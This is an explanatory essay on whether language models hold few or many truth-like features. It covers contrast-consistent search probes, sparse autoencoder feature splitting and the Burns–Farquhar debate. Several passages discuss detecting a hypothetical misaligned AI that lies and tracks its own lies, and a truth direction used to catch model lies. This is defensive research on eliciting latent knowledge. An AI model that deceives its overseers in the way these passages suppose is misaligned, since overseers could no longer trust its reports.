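# How many truth-like features does a language model have? Feature splitting and the problem of grain

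## Truth probes, sparse autoencoders and the counting question

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to sort statements into true and false. Researchers can train one on statements they have already labeled as true or false. Some methods need no labels, which makes them attractive for questions that people cannot check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known label-free method, contrast-consistent search (CCS).

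One model can yield many such probes. An Alignment Forum post, *what discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, reports running CCS twenty times on the same model, with each new probe at right angles to all the earlier ones, and finding that all twenty did about equally well. Anyone relying on one of these probes has to say how many different things the twenty track. They could all be noisy readings of a single property, or some could track truth while others track what most people believe or what a character in the text believes.

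Plans for choosing among candidate truth features depend on how many there are. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. It is truth-like if its values over statements behave as truth values would, for example by being opposite for a statement and its negation. Collin Burns has conjectured that a model represents only a few truth-like features, so that a little extra information would single out the right one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a related hope that at least one of many label-free predictors follows truth and that a weighted vote could exploit this. They pooled 128 or 256 probes. One test used political comments labeled separately for factual correctness and political stance. Almost every method they ran sorted the comments by political leaning, even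 when prompted for factual correctness. Some of the pooled probes did not, but pooling did not work reliably across their tests. A vote of 256 probes is much less useful if most of them track the same property, and the number of probes alone is not enough to tell whether they do.

### Probes and truth directions

A language model reads the statements "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at every layer it has a vector of activations for each token. Probes usually read the residual stream, the main channel that each layer reads from and adds to, at the last token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains that this position has had access to the whole statement, because each position in such a model receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

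A linear probe multiplies that vector $x$ by a list of weights $\theta$, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A good truth probe might return 0.95 for "Grass is green" and 0.05 for its negation. The probe's truth direction is the vector of its weights $\theta$ in activation space. A flat boundary perpendicular to this direction separates true statements from false ones.

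*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "direction". One is the direction that best separates true from false statements. The other is the direction in which the activations of a statement like "Grass is green" would have to be pushed to make the model treat it as false. The two coincide when the other features in the data are unrelated to truth. When truth correlates with another feature, such as how common a phrase is, the separating direction can tilt away from the other one. A direction that sorts statements well may therefore be a poor one for changing the model's behaviour.

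### Contrast-consistent search

CCS starts from yes-no questions and writes out each one with both answers: "Is grass green? Yes" and "Is grass green? No". One member of each pair is true and the other false, and nobody has to know which. The model processes both texts, giving activations $x^+$ for the "Yes" version and $x^-$ for the "No" version. The most obvious difference between the two is the final word, so Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" vectors and the average "No" activation from all the "No" vectors. They then fit $\theta$ and $b$ to make the sum of two terms as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

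$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as those of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the confidence term penalises this. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the consistency term is 0 and the confidence term is 0.25. For 0.95 and 0.05, the terms are 0 and 0.0025. For 0.9 and 0.9, which mark both the statement and its negation as true, they are 0.64 and 0.81.

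Neither term in the loss contains a correct answer, so the method needs no labels. The only outside information it uses is that the two texts contradict each other. This leaves the probe's sign ambiguous, because a probe that gets every pair right has the same loss as one that gets every pair wrong. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever sign gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose it without labels in principle. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

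It is unclear how much of this success comes from the logic of negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss does not favour truth over other yes-no properties. Let $h$ be any yes-no property of the questions, coded as 1 or 0, and let the probe return $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof does not show that a linear probe on real activations could express every such $h$, but it does mean that something other than the loss has to explain why CCS finds truth when it does.

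Schouten and Bloem explain much of this. On three simple true-false datasets, full CCS scored 99 to 100%, the confidence term alone 96 to 100%, and the consistency term alone only 64 to 70%. Using other means to block the constant answer of 0.5 did not fix the consistency term's low scores. They argue that the confidence term pulls the probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot. The consistency term alone is easy to satisfy, because along a direction where the activations barely vary, every probability is near 0.5 and any two add up to about one.

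CCS tends to pick out whatever contrast is prominent in the activations, and that contrast is often truth because of how researchers build the pairs. In the Alignment Forum post, the CCS loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss a probe would get by outputting 0.4 for every statement. So a probe can classify well without consistently giving a statement and its negation opposite values.

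### Sparse autoencoders

A probe is trained to detect one property chosen in advance, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for many at once without anyone specifying them beforehand. SAEs are used because of superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than its activations have dimensions. Some features must then share dimensions, so a single number in the activation vector can respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is meant to separate these features by rebuilding each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

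Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is not the squeezing function of the probe but one that returns zero or a positive number. The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a new list $f(x)$ in which most entries are zero. Each entry belongs to one latent, the SAE's learned unit, and a latent fires on a text when its entry is above zero. The decoder gives each latent a direction of its own (a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$), scales that direction by the latent's value, and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original vector. Training minimises

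$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where the first part measures the error of the reconstruction and $S$ is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the amount of latent activity. A common choice for $S$ is the sum of the latents' values. With that choice researchers fix every decoder direction at length one, since the autoencoder could otherwise shrink all the values, stretch the directions to match, and escape the penalty. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate: a larger value buys fewer active latents with a worse reconstruction. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values for each input, or give each latent a threshold below which it counts as zero.

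An SAE's dictionary is the set of all its decoder directions. Its size is the number of latents, which researchers choose before training. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents. The average number of latents active at once rose only from about 35 in the smallest dictionary to about 44 in the largest, while the reconstruction error fell by more than half.

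Much of the literature uses "feature" for both a property of the language model and a unit of the SAE, which makes the counting question hard even to state. The SAE is trained afterwards, and its units, called latents, are at best estimates of the model's features. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one of the model's features among several latents. They also cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which scored close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

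Two things that happen to latents matter most for counting. Suppose a small dictionary contains a single "true statement" latent, which fires on true statements of every kind.

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Hypothetically, a general latent for "true statement" could be replaced by one for "true statement about geography", another for "true statement about arithmetic", and so on. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a real and harmless example, in which one latent is for tokens that start with a capital L and another is for tokens that start with a lowercase l.

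Feature absorption leaves the general latent in place, but that latent fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. The "true statement" latent would still look general, yet stay at zero on "Paris is in France", because the "true statement about geography" latent fires there and its decoder direction includes the general truth direction. Chanin and colleagues found a "starts with S" latent that doesn't fire on the word "short", where a latent for that particular word fires instead. They attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which is smaller for one active latent than for two.

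### Four things a count could be of

A model has no definite number of truth-like features until we specify what makes two candidates the same feature. At least four ways of counting are in use, and they can give different totals for the same model.

A high count is easiest to get by counting directions. In the experiment with twenty probes, removing the first probe's direction from the activations of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, only lowered the next probe's accuracy from 92% to 91%, which suggests that the model has many truth directions. But the same post reports that removing a different direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, lowered accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. This result suggests that there is only one truth direction.

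Both results can be true. If twenty activations each equal the same truth value plus a little noise of their own, each makes a good probe, and the twenty directions are at right angles to each other. Subtracting their average from each leaves only noise. A commenter under the post suggested that the finding may be more a fact about linear algebra than about language models, and this seems right as far as the number of directions is concerned.

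One could train an SAE and count the latents that fire on true statements but not on false ones. In the hypothetical case above, this gives one latent for the small dictionary and several for the larger one, although the language model is the same. Absorption also makes counting harder, because the general latent no longer fires on some of the true statements it should cover, and it is unclear whether to count the geography latent as a second item or as a missing piece of the first.

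A labeling assigns "true" or "false" to every statement in some set. If we count labelings, two probes with very different directions count as one when they label every statement the same way. Two probes can both be accurate and still label some statements differently. Probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% on the same statements could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 17% of them, depending on how many mistakes they share.

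The count also depends on which statements are used. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model to sort texts by topic, with a prompt that described the general position of a character called Alice but not her answer to each question. They trained CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes learned Alice's opinion, while on other topics the probes were relatively good at giving the correct answer. Someone who tested them only on the other topics could have concluded that they had all found the same feature.

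**Mechanisms.** A mechanism is a part of the model's computation that determines whether something is true or uses the result later. Mechanisms can't be counted from any of the other tallies, since a probe shows only that information is present in the activations. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation, and they put a successful probe near the bottom. A claim near the top requires intervening on the model, for example by ablation (removing the contribution of a direction or a latent), and measuring how its behaviour changes. The number of mechanisms may differ from the number of directions, because one mechanism might affect many directions and two might write to the same one.

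In the imaginary case of the twenty noisy numbers, counting directions gives twenty, and counting labelings gives one, or nearly one if the noise is small. The number of mechanisms is unknown, because the activations could look the same whether one process or several produced the twenty numbers.

There are three competing views on how many truth-like features a model has. The first is that it has a small, definite number, which better methods will find. The second is that the number depends on the dictionary, so features can be counted only at a chosen grain, or level of detail. The third is that truth directions range from general ones, which work for many kinds of statement, to specific ones, which work for only a few.

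## The view that a model has a small, definite number of truth-like features

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, made the main argument for this view in 2022. It is about a future language model that knows things no human knows. Such a model would still have learned from human text, so a label-free search might return what a human would say about a question instead of what the model itself believes. Burns expects researchers to be able to tell the two apart, for these reasons:

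1. Truth obeys rules of consistency, such as opposite values for a statement and its negation, and few other features in a model are likely to obey them.
2. A model will consistently represent only a small number of features that do.
3. Something like CCS can find them all, for example by finding one, then looking for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.
4. One of them will be whether the statement is actually true, as far as the model can tell.
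5. A little extra information is enough to pick that one out, and it need not come from human labels.

The argument for a short list is that few truth-like features are useful to a language model, which learns to represent whatever helps it predict text. It often helps to know whether a claim is true and whether a person would think so, but it rarely helps to know what Bill Gates in particular would think, unless the prompt asks about him. Burns limits his claim to features that the model represents *consistently*, so the claim allows for any number of others that appear only with particular prompts.

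The list may not include the model's own belief. Burns argued that a model shown a run of hard questions with correct answers would predict more correct answers, and would therefore keep track of whether the text so far is true. He put the probability that superhuman models will represent truth in this way at about 75 to 80%, mostly because he expected that researchers could adjust the prompt or the training if necessary. He guessed that the models of the time might represent only what a human would say is true, in which case they would have one truth-like feature, and it would not be the model's own belief.

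A fairly large number of candidates can still count as "few" here. Picking one item out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, or that many yes-no questions if each answer halves the list. Burns expected to need one to three bits, which means two to eight candidates, and thought that ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. The length of the list matters less than whether it is complete and whether its entries differ in observable ways.

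For the last step, he suggests using questions that only a superhuman model can answer. On these, the feature for what a human would say should stay near 50/50, while the feature for what the model believes should give a confident answer. It is harder to rule out the feature for what a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with those of its developers) would say. Burns suggests that such a system has to keep track of its own lies. If so, the misaligned candidate's representations should predict where the two candidates disagree better than the honest candidate's do.

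### Evidence for one general truth direction

The main experiments supporting this view date from 2023 and 2024 and used now-outdated models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected simple statements that were uncontroversially true or false, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", and recorded the activations of LLaMA-13B at the final full stop. Within each dataset, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups along the two directions in which the activations varied most. After they removed the few directions of greatest variation, a linear probe could recover almost no information about truth.

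The directions for different datasets did not always agree, however. The line from false to true statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the line for the same statements with "not" added. For "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the two lines pointed in nearly opposite directions. Marks and Tegmark consider three explanations:

- The model has no truth feature, only other features that sometimes correlate with truth.
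- It has a separate truth feature for each type of statement.
- It has one truth feature, but other features correlate with truth in some datasets and against it in others.

A small example shows how a single truth feature could produce the right angle. Let truth be the direction $(1, 1)$ and let some other feature be $(-1, 1)$. If the other feature matches truth in plain statements about cities, true and false statements differ along the sum, $(0, 2)$. If it is the opposite of truth in the negated statements, they differ along the difference, $(2, 0)$. These two directions are at right angles, although the truth direction is the same in both cases.

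The best evidence for a shared feature is transfer between unrelated topics. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons of numbers, and with every training method they used, the probes classified Spanish-English translations as true or false with at least 92% accuracy. Probes they trained to tell likely text from unlikely text generally did poorly on the true-false datasets, so the truth probes were detecting more than plausibility. Shifting the activations along the truth direction at a few places also made the model treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

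Marks and Tegmark also found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, which they take as support for a single feature. This is weaker evidence, because a model with separate truth features for plain and negated statements would give the same result, since a probe trained on both kinds could add the two features. The transfer from numbers to Spanish is harder to explain that way. In other tests, transfer between truth probes was much poorer.

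Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, worked out what the second direction is. They approximate the activation vector of a statement as

$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the dataset, $\tau$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p$ is $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does so only for affirmative statements, and for negated ones it points the opposite way. They fit both by least squares to labeled statements.

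| Statement | $\tau$ (multiplies $t_G$) | $p$ | $\tau p$ (multiplies $t_P$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly $t_G + t_P$, while one trained only on negated statements learns roughly $t_G - t_P$. Their dot product is $\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$, which is zero when $t_G$ and $t_P$ are equally long. This would produce the right angle that Marks and Tegmark saw.

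Only one of the two directions, $t_G$, is a truth-like feature. In the table, its multiplier changes sign when a statement is negated, just as the statement's truth value flips. The multiplier of $t_P$ stays the same under negation, and it tracks whether the city is in the country. So a defender of the small count can accept a two-dimensional subspace and still count one truth-like feature in it.

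In LLaMA3-8B, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. When Bürger and colleagues left one topic out of the training data and tested on it, the AUROC stayed close to 1. The direction also worked on statements with "and" or "or" and on German translations, though the training data included neither. A classifier based on it was 94% accurate at detecting lies the model told in more realistic scenarios. Bürger and colleagues found a similar subspace in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families.

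*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows that the two-dimensional picture depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, $t_P$ explains about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, compared with about 10% for $t_G$. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues chose for LLaMA3-8B, each explains about 33%. In the middle layers, $t_G$ becomes dominant and $t_P$'s share shrinks. For simple facts, the model seems to converge on one truth direction, although the probes converge less for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists.

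### Why a single truth variable might form

These experiments do not explain why a network trained to predict text would have a general truth feature. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the feature arises because true and false statements cluster in text. Annotators had marked whether each event in a collection of news articles really happened, and about 2.1% of the events were certainly false. If false events were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about twice as high. A model that detects one false claim on a page can therefore predict the next claim a little better.

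They built an artificial language to test this. Each text has four tokens, $x\,y\,x'\,y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects (say, "the capital of France") and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes ("Paris"). With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random draws from a large set. Suppose the model has memorised the correct attributes and has to predict $y'$. If it ignores whether the first pair was correct, it can do no better than give the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ every time. If it keeps track of this, it can be certain on true texts and spread its bets on false ones. As the set of attributes grows, the average saving in prediction loss approaches

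$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

which is one bit at $\rho = 0.5$ and about 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$. Even this small saving was enough. At $\rho = 0.99$, a one-layer model memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training, and a linear truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

Ravfogel and colleagues can also explain how the model computes it. The attention layer adds together what it has stored about the subject and about the attribute. When the two match, parts of the sum cancel and leave a shorter vector. A later step rescales the vectors to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect. The rescaling also makes the model's predictions more confident after a true pair.

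Some of this carries over to a real model. When two false sentences came before a question, LLaMA3-8B gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower than after true ones. Adding the difference between its average activations on true and false sentences tended to raise that probability.

The toy model is limited as evidence about the number of truth-like features because it can gain from tracking only one variable, whether a text is all correct or all random. Real text also includes writers who are wrong in consistent ways, such as believers in a particular conspiracy theory, and the same argument suggests that tracking their beliefs would lower the loss too. Ravfogel and colleagues trained on one relation at a time, such as where people work, and left open whether different relations would share a truth direction. In their setup, "true" also just means the attribute that most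 often follows a subject in the training data, so their experiments could not separate truth from what people usually say.

### How many features pass the test

Farquhar and colleagues dispute the first premise, that few features have truth's consistency structure. Besides proving that any yes-no property can reach zero CCS loss, they prove that any probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen answers, without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the conversion replaces both of its probabilities, $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$, with one minus their value. If the two added up to 1.1 before, they now add up to 0.9. The consistency term squares the sum's distance from one, so it stays the same. The original confidence term favours low probabilities and would change, so the proof uses a symmetric version of the loss, whose confidence term does not change.

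There are $2^{100}$ ways to answer 100 yes-no questions, and the negation-consistency loss scores them all equally. That leaves 100 bits to settle, whereas Burns hoped for one to three. Any narrowing has to come from the model, which may represent only a few of these answer lists in a way that a linear probe can easily read.

One of their experiments shows that an irrelevant list can be easy to read from a model. They had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two other label-free methods on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

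CCS can learn this even though both texts in a pair end with the same word and the probe has to give them opposite values. A commenter under a companion post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues explained that the probe reads a combination of two properties. It gives a high value if the text ends in "Banana" and has the label "positive", or if it ends in "Shed" and has the label "negative", and a low value otherwise. The commenter also said that language models represent such combinations linearly. If so, a model could have a separate feature that passes the negation test for each yes-no property it combines with the answer in this way, and there could be a great many such properties.

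This does not refute Burns's second premise, because the banana feature is not useful to a model on ordinary text. Farquhar and colleagues have a separate argument against that premise. They expect language models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people, because doing so helps predict text from the internet. They disagree with Burns about whether a model represents these beliefs all the time or only when a prompt makes them relevant.

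There is little direct evidence on either side. Farquhar and colleagues say in their post that they have no solid empirical evidence against the idea of a short list. They tried to get CCS to find the beliefs of people with particular political views, using a dataset of claims on which such people tend to be mistaken, and got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of them still gave their original hypothesis a probability of 90 to 95%, and one gave it 75%. In an experiment where each prompt stated a character's opinion of a film, the probes did follow the opinion. But the paper notes that the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

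Fabien Roger, in *what discovering latent knowledge did and did not find*, questions whether a few bits would be enough. Combinations of his twenty probes are often good probes themselves, so including or leaving out each of the twenty directions already gives $2^{20}$ candidates, or about a million, and picking one takes at least 20 bits. Burns replied that he would count all of these directions as one feature if they sort statements into roughly the same two groups. He took the collapse in accuracy after Roger removed the mean difference as a sign that there is functionally just one. Roger reports the probes' accuracy but not how often they agree with each other, which one would need to know to settle this.

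Two of his other results are compatible with a single prominent feature. Untrained probes with random weights reached an average accuracy of 75% on some easy datasets, after he picked the better sign for each probe. This suggests that truth accounts for much of the variation in the activations there. CCS also found roughly the same direction each time he restarted it with new random weights, at least on datasets where it was accurate.

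In their 2026 tests, Canavan and colleagues examined whether methods choose the right feature when others are more prominent. They gave Llama 3.1 8B mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. They also tested the methods on labelling comments from news sites as sexually explicit or not. All but one of the methods gave labels that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

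The list of candidates may still be short. In the professor example, perhaps only two matter, whether the solution is correct and whether the professor agrees with it. One bit of information would be enough to tell them apart, yet label-free methods often went wrong. These failures are more of a problem for the premise that researchers can find and list all the candidates, because a method that keeps returning the most prominent feature may never find the one that tracks truth.

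### Adding more constraints

A defender of the small count can reply that a truth feature must satisfy other rules besides negation. For the statements A, B and "A and B", negation consistency allows all eight assignments of true and false, as long as each negation gets the opposite value. The rule that "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are true leaves only four. A feature like "Banana" would almost certainly break this rule somewhere in a large set of statements. Farquhar and colleagues agree that better methods could avoid such trivial distractors.

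Logic can't remove the remaining four, because each describes a way the world could be. With $n$ independent facts, $2^n$ assignments always remain. A person with false but coherent beliefs passes every logical test, so if a model represents many such people, logical rules can't rule any of them out.

Some indirect evidence suggests that truth itself would pass stricter tests. The general direction that Bürger and colleagues found works for "and" and "or" statements without training on them. But they used labels to find it, so we don't know whether a label-free method with the same rules would find it too. Canavan and colleagues mention richer consistency properties as a hope, but did not test them.

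They tested some other additions. One was to train a probe on the CCS loss together with labels for easy questions (comparisons of numbers). Another was to weight the pooled probes by how well they did on those questions. These sometimes helped, but not reliably. A method that groups similar activation pairs and normalises each group separately, to make distracting features less prominent, made no appreciable difference to CCS on the problems with the professor.

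Burns's own proposal depends on a feature staying near 50/50 when there is no answer to give. Canavan and colleagues ran a related test on Llama 3.1 70B, mixing mathematics problems with political value judgments that have no objectively correct answer. They measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the mathematics. That share would be near 100% if the scores for political claims stayed close to the middle, and 50% if both kinds of statement had the same spread of scores. It was below 60% for every label-free method, including some that did well on the mathematics. This is discouraging, but Burns had a slightly different case in mind, a feature for human opinion on questions too hard for humans.

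Even if the test worked, it would only rule out candidates that know less than the model does. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a superhuman model could also represent the beliefs of other superhuman systems, including one almost identical to itself that is wrong about the point in question. To exclude these, a constraint would have to pick out the model's own knowledge. They find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of others, but they spent some time looking for a constraint that uses this difference and did not find one.

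## The view that the number depends on the dictionary

Counting a model's features would be simple if a sparse autoencoder listed them all, and researchers once hoped that a large enough one would. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They thought it natural to suppose that there is a "basic set" of meaningful directions, which combine into more complex ones. Leask and colleagues credit them with the conjecture that a large enough dictionary might identify the model's "true features". Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

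The same work contains an early example of splitting. One dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three: one for the letters in base64 strings, one for the digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary characters. Someone who believes in true features can say that the first dictionary was too coarse, but then the splitting has to end at a dictionary whose latents are the right ones.

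Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). If a canonical dictionary existed, one could count a model's truth-like features by going through its entries. Leask and colleagues argue that autoencoders do not find such a set, using separate methods to test completeness and atomicity.

### Stitching and completeness

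Stitching means moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measuring how well the combination rebuilds the activations. Adding a latent reduces the error if the smaller dictionary lacked the information that the latent carries. If the dictionary already had that information, the error grows because the sum now contains it twice. Leask and colleagues tried this on their GPT-2 Small dictionaries, and then on two public dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

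There are far too many combinations of latents to test, so they used a shortcut. For each decoder direction $d_i$ in the larger dictionary, they found its highest cosine similarity to any direction $e_j$ in the smaller one:

$$s_i = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

A latent is novel if $s_i$ is below a threshold and a reconstruction latent otherwise. The paper sets the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, based on how adding single latents changed the error.

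The second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary has 1,536 latents, of which 657 were novel compared with the smallest dictionary, which has 768. One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's is only 0.29 higher. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

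Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller dictionary, so Leask and colleagues linked each one to the latents it resembled there and swapped each linked group as a whole. They went from 768 latents to 12,288 by alternating between adding novel latents and swapping in reconstruction latents, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

The novel latents show that small dictionaries leave some information out altogether, in addition to describing other information coarsely. So if a small dictionary has no truth latent, that is weak evidence that the model does not represent truth. The exact number of novel latents is less informative because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the threshold divides similarities that vary continuously.

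### Meta-SAEs and atomicity

Even if small dictionaries leave things out, using the largest one may not solve the problem. Leask and colleagues noticed that some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once. These latents seemed to combine simpler ones, which is different from splitting.

They explain this with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent for a blue square, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The larger dictionary contains no additional information.

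To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, they trained a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another autoencoder. The meta-SAE was trained to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from a set of 2,304 meta-latents, using about four at a time. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It decomposed a latent for rugby into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R.

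To check whether the meta-latents made sense, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the ones active for a given latent and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. The meta-SAE did only slightly worse when they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from such a dictionary.

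This suggests that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of what makes the Einstein direction distinctive may be in the remaining 45%. A model could have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction happens to lie near those for scientists and for Germany. Shi and colleagues note that the meta-SAE rebuilds directions without testing activations or interventions, so it does not show whether the model uses the whole or the parts.

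Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete dictionary of atomic features.

### Agreement between training runs

A canonical set also has to be unique, so two training runs on the same activations should find the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. Because latents come in no particular order, they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other and maximizes the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the decoder directions and once for the encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

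Two dictionaries with 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their latents. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Even when nine Pythia dictionaries were trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in the other dictionary was unrelated.

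Leask and colleagues found much more agreement between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, with 94% of latents having a similar one in the other dictionary. The size and design of the autoencoders probably explain most of the difference. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. They also found more agreement between autoencoders with a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, the kind used for GPT-2, than between those that keep only the $k$ largest values. Longer training also raised agreement, so some of the disagreement may come from stopping too early.

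Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a universal list of the model's features. But two runs can produce different latents that still contain much of the same information. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and make predictions. The other latents change from run to run but are concentrated in subspaces that do reappear. Similarly, two people can draw axes in different directions on the same sheet of paper and still agree on the number of dimensions.

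### The argument applied to truth

Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose wrote about features in general. Applying their results to truth is an inference, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Counting truth-like latents requires a dictionary.
2. Dictionaries of different sizes, or from different seeds, can contain different numbers of them.
3. No size or seed is the correct one.
4. So "how many truth-like latents are there?" has an answer only relative to a dictionary.

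The argument is valid, but none of these experiments tests step 2 for truth features. A general truth latent might be one of the stable ones. There might also be no such latent at any dictionary size, because a latent that fires on a large share of inputs adds a lot to the sparsity penalty, and the autoencoder may reach a lower loss by leaving that information out.

It is also unclear how much the number of latents matters for Burns's plan, because the plan depends on the number of candidates. Suppose a general truth latent splits into ten, one for each of ten topics. The latent for true statements about geography is zero for both "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 is not 4", so it fails the negation test outside geography. The other nine fail outside their own topics in the same way, so none of the ten is a candidate for truth in general.

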